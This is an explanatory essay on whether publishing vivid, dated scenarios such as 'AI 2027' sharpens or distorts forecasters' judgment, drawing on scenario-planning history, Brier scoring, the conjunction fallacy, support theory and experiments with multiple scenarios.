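# Does publishing vivid, dated scenarios improve or distort forecasters' later judgment?

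## The question and the terms it needs

A scenario is a story of how events unfold, in causal order and with concrete detail. Planners in armies, oil companies and governments have written scenarios since the mid-twentieth century, usually several at once, to prepare for futures they could not predict. A dated scenario also gives dates for its events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a dated scenario about artificial intelligence. In it, the first clumsy AI agents appear in mid-2025, a fictional company builds the world's largest data centres late that year, and superhuman AI arrives in 2027.

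People disagree about how publishing such a story affects a forecaster's later judgment. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it helps. They found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and argued that concrete predictions let everyone evaluate years later who was right. The opposing view is that a forecaster who has spent months on a story and signed it will keep interpreting events through it, and so will revise too little and too late. Both effects could occur in the same person. Publishing may also make little difference.

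### One expectation in three forms

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to take over most programming. Here are three ways to put that, with invented numbers and dates:

- A vague remark: "AI will transform software work before long."
- A probability with a deadline: "There is a 50% chance that, by the end of 2029, the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding."
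- A dated story: "In spring 2028 a leading lab stops hiring programmers. By autumn its AI agents write and test nearly all new code. In early 2029 the lab lets most of its engineers go, and the few who stay decide what to build."

A critic can do nothing with the vague remark, because almost any future fits "transform" and "before long".

The probability is much easier to check. The event it refers to comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast revision by the group behind *AI 2027*, which calls such a system an Automated Coder. At the end of 2029 a critic can ask whether one exists, though answering takes some judgment, since companies may never face that exact choice. But one outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, so the critic would need the results of many forecasts.

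With the story, a critic can start checking in spring 2028, and can check the order of events and the causes as well as the end point. But the story has no probabilities. If the hiring freeze comes a year late, the forecaster can reply that the story was only one of many possible futures (Kokotajlo and colleagues gave that warning in advance about their own scenario), and the critic has no agreed way to say how bad a one-year miss is.

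The choice of event matters as much as the deadline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two events that sound alike. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Two traditions with different aims

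Scenario planning grew out of war games. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, took the word "scenario" from film and theatre, where it meant a brief plot sketch. Herman Kahn was the central figure. strategy+business traces the method to the late 1940s, when Kahn began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes how Kahn later showed the US Air Force several paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Kahn insisted that all of them were hypothetical, and he saw no use for probabilities.

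According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, took part in a 1967 exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. Wack later made the scenario method famous. In *Scenarios* (1985), he argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often accurate. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will look much like today, and this assumption fails when a major shift comes, which is when a company most needs warning.

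In September 1972 Wack's team gave Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. One family put a disruption of oil supply in 1975, when oil producers and companies were due to renegotiate a price agreement. The disruption came in autumn 1973, so as a dated forecast it was right about the event but wrong about the date by about two years. Wack was more worried that, months after the presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The planners had at first wanted scenarios that would not embarrass them when compared with reality. From then on they wanted to change how managers pictured reality.

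*Ghost in a Shell* gives a less admiring account, in which Shell also used its scenarios to influence Western governments and the public when OPEC (the oil producers' organisation) and the debate over limits to growth were challenging the oil companies. On either account, the planners were not mainly trying to get dates right. Harvard Business Review (2013) said that Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future". Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, similarly present the method as an aid to decisions and learning.

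A probabilistic forecast states the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined time, and its purpose is to be accurate. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as competitions that reveal who produces the more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored a tournament in which five university groups competed (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) assessed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 events over two years.

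Scenario planners disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Wack refused, because the stories would then look too much like forecasts. Wack's successors added that numbers suggest a precision nobody has, and that teams can agree on which stories are plausible but rarely on how likely each one is. Millett, who ran scenario projects at the Battelle research institute, argues that planners who say they treat all scenarios equally in practice come to favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. In Millett's view, having to state a probability exposes hidden assumptions and gives people something to revise as news comes in. This seems right, but the argument rests on experience with more than 100 projects, mostly using the method Millett recommends, and includes no test of whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate.

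*AI 2027* falls between the traditions. Scenario planners usually write between two and seven stories, and the Climate Change Science Program calls it "a fundamental error" to take one of them as a confident prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one story with two endings, called it their best guess, and named predictive accuracy as their goal. It is therefore fair to grade the scenario on its accuracy, but not as though they had put 100% on every date.

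### Four ingredients and three effects

Public argument about dated scenarios runs four things together. Narrative detail means the named actors, causes and scenes. A date ties an event to the calendar. Publication means that outsiders can read the forecast and know whose it is. Grading means that somebody later compares the forecast with what happened. Each can occur without the others:

| Example | Narrative detail | Date | Publication | Grading |
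|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell's 1972 scenarios | Yes | Yes, 1975 for the oil disruption | No, though some governments got presentations | Informal |
| A tournament forecast | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes, by a fixed score |
| A company head's remark that human-level AI is five years away | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Invited |

The separation matters in practice because, if forecasters do become stubborn after publishing a dated story, the remedy depends on the cause. If the narrative detail is to blame, they could publish bare probabilities instead. If the cause is having taken a public position, they could write the story without publishing it. If the cause is that nobody scores the story, they could set a scoring rule and a date for applying it, and publish as before.

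Publishing a scenario could also affect three different things: the author's judgment, the judgment of other forecasters who read it, and the public record. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that working out a complete scenario made them notice questions they had missed and change their minds about how likely some possibilities were. They also encouraged readers to state their disagreements publicly, and they wanted a record that people could use years later.

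These effects can go in opposite directions. An author might revise promptly while thousands of readers stay anchored to the original year. Or the author might never revise, and the public record would still improve because everyone could see who had been wrong and about what. To measure the effect on authors, a researcher would compare people who published with similar people who didn't; for readers, the comparison would be between people who saw the story and people who never did.

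### How far a forecast should move

Updating means changing a forecast in response to new evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the correct amount. It is easiest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 40% chance, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Then evidence turns up that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by three gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. A forecaster who moves only to 45% has underreacted, and one who jumps to 90% has overreacted. If the evidence were equally likely either way, the forecaster should stay at 40%.

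This last case is common in dated stories. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the AI agents of mid-2025 would be impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. Plenty of people who expected slow progress would have said the same. Such an event is about as likely if progress is slow as if it is fast, so seeing it happen should barely change anyone's view of 2027, however satisfying the match feels.

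Forecasters have to judge the "three times" ratio themselves, though, and someone attached to a story can do the arithmetic correctly and still skew the ratio in the story's favour.

### Scoring probabilities

The standard measure of probabilistic forecasts is the Brier score, which Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. For each possible outcome, the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not) is squared, and the squares are added up. The Brier score is the average of these sums over many forecasts, and it ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

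A forecast of 90% that an event will happen implies 10% that it won't. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Many writers use only the first squared term, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* does. This halves every score, so scores from different sources may not be comparable.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.42. Saying 100% to sound bold raises the expected score to 0.60, which is worse than the 0.50 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

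Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they rate at 70% happen. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42, where lower is better. The actual forecaster scored 0.19 because they could partly tell wet occasions from dry ones.

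Ten forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, and forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, are even harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until AGI arrives or the deadlines pass, critics have to judge these forecasts by intermediate events and by how forecasters revise them.

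### The most likely year and the middle year

The modal year is the single most likely year for an event. The median is the time by which the event is 50% likely. For AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, the two can lie years apart, because the event can't happen in the past but may take decades or never come. Here is an invented forecast with that lopsided shape:

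| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 7% | 52% |
| 2031 or later, or never | 48% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2030. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 76% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year. Anyone who hears "2027" one month and "2030" the next will think the forecast has moved three years later, even though it hasn't changed.

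*AI 2027* was this kind of scenario. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, later wrote in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the story followed the modal year, while in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, another of the five, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and because "it would be annoying to change".

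A forecaster can change a probability in a moment, but moving a story by a year means rewriting it. Here the forecaster updated their view and left the story unchanged, so readers need the stated numbers as well as the text to tell whether a forecaster has stopped updating.

### What would count as improvement

Publishing a dated scenario improves judgment if the people it affects go on to make more accurate forecasts than they otherwise would have, and if they revise their forecasts in the direction and by the amount the evidence warrants. Both tests are needed because a forecaster can ignore the evidence and be right by luck, or weigh it properly and still be wrong.

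Persuasiveness and fame don't count as better judgment, because a scenario can win a huge audience, and even change policy, without improving anyone's probabilities. Frequent revision doesn't count by itself either, since a forecaster who shifts the date every month without new evidence is only adding noise.

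## Does vivid detail make a future seem more likely?

Adding an event to a story can't make the story more likely to come true. For example, a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations can't be more likely than the break alone, because every future with both events includes the break. Psychologists call this the conjunction rule: P(A and B) ≤ P(B). It holds whether or not one event causes the other.

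People often break the rule, and professional forecasters have done so too.

### The Istanbul experiment

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group judged the chance that both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would happen that year. Both groups answered on a nine-step scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

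The forecasters who saw only the break gave it an average probability of 0.14%. Those who also saw the invasion gave the two events together 0.47%, more than three times as much. (Both averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) The difference is statistically significant (p < .01), but it is only a third of a percentage point, so the experiment doesn't show that a story can make people expect an event they would otherwise think very unlikely.

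Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with two other outcomes:

| Outcome | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet break in relations | Invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 245 students, in two groups | 2.2% | 3.1% |

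Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 1% chance, and that relations would break off in 30% of invasions. The chance of both is then 0.3%. But the 30% comes to mind first, and the forecaster doesn't lower it enough.

A dated scenario presents causes along with the outcome, so its readers, much like the forecasters who read about Poland, may never judge the outcome on its own. Statistical training gives them little protection. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, trained people did better when they could see that one statement included the other, but they made the same errors as everyone else when each group judged only one statement.

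### Did people misread the question?

In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described a character called Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", in which case they broke no rule of probability by ranking "feminist bank teller" as more likely. Dulany and Hilton (1991) argued in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* that this ranking is a fallacy only if people understand "bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers.

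Tversky and Kahneman tried several clearer versions of the question to rule out a misreading, which reduced the error but did not eliminate it. When they changed the shorter statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students still rated the longer one as more likely. When they offered a choice of bets with a hypothetical $10 prize, 56% of 60 students bet on the longer statement.

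They also asked 103 practising physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked a rare symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom. Misreading can't explain much of this, because 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question said they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms too.

A misreading is also less likely in the Istanbul experiment. Yudkowsky argues in *Conjunction Fallacy* that because each group saw only one statement, nothing prompted anyone to read the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion". This seems mostly right. A forecaster might still have pictured a suspension with no apparent cause and rated only that, but judging one version of the event instead of all of them is the mistake at issue.

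Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages makes a bigger difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't exceed the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. The researchers then described a survey of 100 men to new students and asked how many of the men fell into each group. The error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% when they first asked how many of the men were over 55.

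This remedy doesn't always work. In a later preregistered replication with 1,032 people, the Linda effect also appeared in frequency estimates, and ambiguity in the word "and" didn't explain it. The effect didn't appear with a second character, James. Tversky and Kahneman said they had built their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

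A reader of a scenario can still use the method by imagining 100 futures that look possible today, then estimating in how many the headline event happens and in how many of those it happens the way the scenario describes.

### Describing the cases inside a category

A story also makes one possibility specific while its rivals stay vague. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. On their theory, a person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for each description, which they call its support:

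judged probability of H = support for H ÷ (support for H + support for the alternative)

"Unpacking" a description means naming some of the cases it covers. The theory predicts that people will judge H more probable when H is unpacked and less probable when the alternative is unpacked.

In an invented example, a reader has 2 units of support for "superhuman AI by the end of 2027" and 6 for "later or never", so the judged probability of the early date is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The reader then sees several ways it could happen by 2027, and support for the early date doubles to 4. The judged probability rises to 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, even if the reader has learned nothing new. If somebody then describes ways AI progress could stall, and support for "later or never" doubles to 12, the judged probability returns to 4 ÷ 16, or 25%.

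Doctors also judged a set of possibilities more likely when more of them were named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a case of abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to two named diagnoses and to "none of the above". The other half had three more named diagnoses on the list. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Doctors with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

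A second experiment is closer to a forecast. The researchers described a heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the chance of one outcome:

- death in hospital: 14%
- survival to discharge but death within a year: 26%
- survival for one to ten years: 55%
- survival for more than ten years: 69%

The four outcomes cover everything that could happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the groups' answers added up to 164%. Each group overrated the outcome it read about because it gave less thought to the others. When the researchers asked medical students about only two possibilities, leaving hospital alive or dying there, the average answers added up to 99%, so people weren't simply overrating whatever they were asked about.

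Respondents could have taken the question as a hint that the named outcome was likely. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, partly because the Tel Aviv physicians knew that other physicians were judging different outcomes. They advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. Someone who has just read a long story about fast AI progress could likewise describe some futures with slow progress in detail before making a forecast. Philip Tetlock's scenario exercises tested whether working through several futures helps.

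In other experiments, unpacking sometimes had no effect or lowered the estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested 162 students with questions about fictional people. One question was how likely a cheerful eight-year-old was to hate some types of pets. Some students saw a typical case ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and others saw an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all the questions, the average answer was 56% with no case named, 57% with a typical case and 45% with an atypical one. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern.

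*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six further studies in which extra detail often made events seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. The longer descriptions were harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely.

Detail can make a future seem more or less likely. A detail that supplies a plausible cause tends to raise a reader's probability estimate, while a strange or contrived one can lower it. A dated scenario usually has both kinds, so its effect on a given reader is hard to predict without testing.

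### Imagining an outcome

The experiments so far varied what people read, but others asked people to imagine an outcome themselves, which is closer to what a scenario's author does. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter win as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

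Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they imagined. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. This suggests that imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely, whereas earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event did so by supplying causes. The groups were small, though, so the study could have missed a modest extra effect of explaining.

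In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They also found that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. This suggests that imagining something can have effects after the exercise is over, although buying a subscription isn't a forecast.

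In a 1991 review of this research, Koehler argued that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Writing a scenario is such a task, and it can last for months. Carroll's experiments didn't test whether the author's added confidence persists.

### The arithmetic of a ten-step story

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying gives the chance that the story holds up to each point:

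| Steps completed | Chance that all of them happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |

A reader who finds every step of a ten-step story convincing may finish it feeling about 80% sure of the ending. But if each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of only about 11%. This result depends heavily on the chance assumed for each step. At 90% per step the whole story has a 35% chance, and at 95% it has a 60% chance.

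It's tempting to conclude that the headline event at the end of the story also has an 11% chance. That would be true only if this story were the sole way to get there. Otherwise:

chance of headline = chance of story + (chance the story fails × chance the headline happens anyway)

If the headline has a 40% chance of happening in some other way when the story fails, its total probability is 0.107 + (0.893 × 0.40), or about 46%. If the other ways have only a 5% chance, the total is about 15%. Most of the disagreement between a scenario's author and a sceptic should therefore be about the other ways, which multiplying the probabilities of the story's steps does not measure.

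Many steps in a dated story aren't needed for its ending. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company builds the world's largest data centres in late 2025. If a different company built them six months later, that part of the story would be wrong, but the chance of superhuman AI would hardly change.

Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls the careless use of this multiplication the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Trump won the nomination.

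Yudkowsky sees three things that go wrong:

- People don't adjust enough for the earlier steps. If Trump survives four stages that Silver thought he might well fail, Silver's picture of the race was probably wrong, and the chance for the fifth stage should go up a lot. It's hard to make that adjustment in advance, while merely imagining the four successes.
- There may be other routes to the outcome, so it may not need every listed step.
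- People tend to choose middling probabilities. Ten stages at 50% each give 0.1%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look impossible by listing more stages.

The Trump forecast is only one case, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman for using the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his estimates were already conditional on the earlier steps and that the other routes were much less likely. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method because it makes forecasters think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

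I think both are partly right. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good way to check how likely a whole story is, but it gives a poor estimate of the story's main outcome unless that outcome requires every step.

### When a story should raise the estimate

A detail can also remind forecasters of a way the event could happen that they had overlooked, in which case a higher estimate is correct. The forecasters who read about Poland may have recognized a plausible way for relations to end, while the others may not have thought of any.

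Some of Tversky and Kahneman's results fit this reading. The effect was smaller for oil, and they suggested this was because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the finding added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Across several such problems, they found that adding a motive tended to raise the estimate when the motive was plausible but not obvious.

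But this can't be the whole explanation. Most people know that older men have more heart attacks, and students still made the error in the health survey. Poland was under martial law in July 1982, so a Soviet invasion was hardly a new idea to professional forecasters, although an invasion may not have come to mind when they read the shorter question.

Even if the forecasters hadn't already considered an invasion, the two averages can't both be right. Either 0.14% was too low for the break or 0.47% was too high for the invasion and the break together. We can't tell from the experiment which was wrong, so we don't know whether the story corrected a mistake or caused one.

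Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because a story suits an outcome with a single chain of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds. The same plan could fail in many ways, each unlikely alone, and no single story conveys their combined probability. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise people planning for AGI to use forecasts to build scenarios worth preparing for, and not to organise everything around one predicted date.

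A forecaster who finds a new route to an event in a story can estimate roughly how much to raise their forecast. Suppose they gave the story's main event 20%, with 15% for routes they had in mind and 5% for routes they hadn't thought of. They then read about a new route, separate from the others, and give it 8%. Their new total is 15% plus 8%, plus whatever they still allow for unknown routes, or between 23% and 28%. If they had already counted that route, they should stay at 20%, however well the author tells the story.

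## Do several scenarios correct the errors of one?

If a vivid story makes its own ending seem too likely, one remedy is to write more stories with different endings, as scenario planners usually do.

Several scenarios could in theory correct the errors of one, because support theory implies that the effects of equally detailed stories about every outcome should roughly cancel out. But the stories have to differ on the question at issue. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow the same fast path to superhuman AI in 2027, so a reader who finishes both still hasn't pictured a future with slow progress.

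Researchers have tested whether several scenarios make people less sure of their forecasts and, less often, whether the forecasts become more accurate. The results are mixed on both questions.

### Do people become less sure?

Suppose a manager is 90% sure that a product's market share next year will be between 12% and 16%. After working through some scenarios, the manager widens the range to between 9% and 20%. That would usually be an improvement, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

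In Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), MBA students chose strategic issues, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave ranges around their best guesses. Their ranges were wider after they had used scenarios. Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning uses the conjunction fallacy, which makes people take unusual stories too seriously, to help offset the overconfidence that makes them ignore such stories.

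In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, however, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident in their forecasts than students who read one. They had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two or none, and then forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none.

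Schoemaker had no control group, so the MBA students might have widened their ranges simply because they were answering a second time. Kuhn and Sniezek did have a control group, and they measured how sure people were that their forecast was right separately from how wide a range of values they thought possible. The number and type of scenarios did affect the width of the range. A forecaster can feel better informed, trust the forecast more and still give a wider range, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

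Who writes the scenarios may also matter. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, reviewed five earlier studies. Confidence fell in the three where people wrote their own scenarios and rose in the two where researchers supplied them. If that pattern holds, writing several scenarios would make an author less confident, but publishing them would make readers more confident. The five studies differed in many other ways, so they can't establish this.

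Later work has not supported Schoemaker's explanation. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) reported that their own similar experiment had failed to reproduce the 1993 finding. After Schoemaker objected to their description of the evidence, Derbyshire and colleagues agreed that the 1993 experiments had never directly tested whether the conjunction fallacy was the cause. "Scenario planning" also covers at least 23 methods, few of which anyone has tested, so a failure with one method is little evidence about the others.

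### Experts judging real investments

Undergraduates forecasting the murder rate differ greatly from the people planners usually work with. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran three workshops with experts for American agencies that had to choose freight projects for the next 30 years. The agencies invited company heads, transport executives and government planners.

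In the first two workshops, the experts first said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert one scenario at random, within groups of similar organisations. The experts read it, discussed it with others who had the same one, and answered the questions again. After lunch they watched videos of all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had judged the investments, and answered a third time.

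By the end, the experts at a state transport department had changed 55% of their judgments, and those at an ocean port had changed 69%. Their overall confidence hardly changed, averaging 81.1% at the port before the workshop and 81.4% after. The scenarios seem to have changed many individual opinions without making the experts more or less confident as a group.

Experts changed their judgments in different directions depending on which scenario they had received. At the port, when a group judged an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of its members' changes were favourable, compared with 47% of changes across all investments. When a group judged an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Some of this agreement is built in, because the same experts' votes decided which investments counted as useful. Still, a random draw apparently influenced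 the advice experts gave on real projects, which is a concern.

At the port, experts who began completely certain changed 37% of their judgments after one scenario, while the others changed 76%. Part of the gap exists because someone who is already certain can't become more certain.

Phadnis and colleagues had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A day of discussion without scenarios might have changed just as many minds. Because the horizon was 30 years, nobody can yet say whether the new judgments were better than the old.

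### Writing a pessimistic scenario and ignoring it

Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people to predict when they would finish an assignment, a forecast that can soon be checked. People are usually too optimistic about this, so imagining what could go wrong ought to make their predictions more accurate.

In their first experiment, students wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic story about an assignment due within three weeks. The realistic stories looked much like the best-case ones. On average, the worst-case stories had students finishing about 18 hours after the deadline. But those students predicted they would really finish 1.4 days before it, about the same as the other groups. Across the three groups, 67% finished later than they had predicted.

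In another experiment, writing both a best-case and a worst-case story did not significantly change students' final predictions of when they would finish. The 99 students wrote the best case first, wrote the worst case first, or wrote neither. On average, they expected to finish 1.8 days early and finished 0.7 days early. The dates in their worst-case stories were more accurate than those in their best-case stories, but the students gave the worst-case dates almost no weight in their final predictions.

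The last two experiments separated writers from readers. First, 98 students wrote stories about completing their tax returns. The researchers told each student whether to make the story optimistic or pessimistic, and whether to make it plausible. Each story then went to a different student, who also saw the writer's instructions and predicted when the writer would really finish. These were the average predictions, in days before the deadline:

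| Story | Writer's prediction | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic and plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic and implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic and plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic and implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

Readers' predictions moved a long way toward whatever story they saw, even though they knew the researchers had dictated its tone. They were wrong in both directions. Among readers whose story's writer later reported a date, those who read optimistic stories expected the return 20 days early, when it actually came 11 days early. Those who read pessimistic stories expected it 6 days early, when it came 13 days early.

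Newby-Clark and colleagues think the writers ignored bad news because they wanted to finish early and believed they could overcome any obstacle. Someone writing about the whole world has much less control over the outcome, so this result may not apply to them. In Carroll's election experiment, for example, imagining either candidate's victory did affect people's forecasts. The results for readers seem more relevant to published scenarios. A reader who sees only one story may rely heavily on it, even after an explicit warning about how it came to be written.

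### Best and worst cases can make forecasts worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested whether it helps to give forecasters an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario together. The participants were 68 business students taking a forecasting course. They saw 20 weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets and forecast the next week's sales. Some also got an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product.

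The sales figures were artificial. Each week's sales were 125 units plus or minus random noise, so the best forecast was always 125. The researchers measured how far from 125 the students' forecasts were:

| Information | Students | Average error, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Past sales only | 23 | 16.9 |
| Past sales and two mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 |
| Past sales and two strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 |

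Commercial forecasting software, using only past sales, had an average error of 10.7. The scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence. Nearly all the students, with or without scenarios, underestimated how much sales varied.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the students paid attention to whichever scenario fitted the latest sales figure. Suppose sales had just jumped to 150 by chance. A student with no scenarios might forecast 135, giving the jump too much weight. A student given both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario might take the optimistic one as a reason to think the jump was real, discount the pessimistic one because it didn't fit the latest figure, and forecast 145.

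The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, because nothing in them could have helped readers find the right answer, which was 125 regardless of the story. Real scenarios sometimes contain useful information, and this design can't measure how much that information would help. It does show that readers may use the news to choose between two opposing stories instead of balancing them against each other. That is worrying in a field where one impressive product launch can seem to confirm a fast scenario.

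In another experiment, people forecast what would happen if a given scenario came true. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that their forecasts became more extreme, and their confidence rose, when they had also seen an opposite scenario. Seeing an optimistic scenario seems to make a pessimistic one look even worse.

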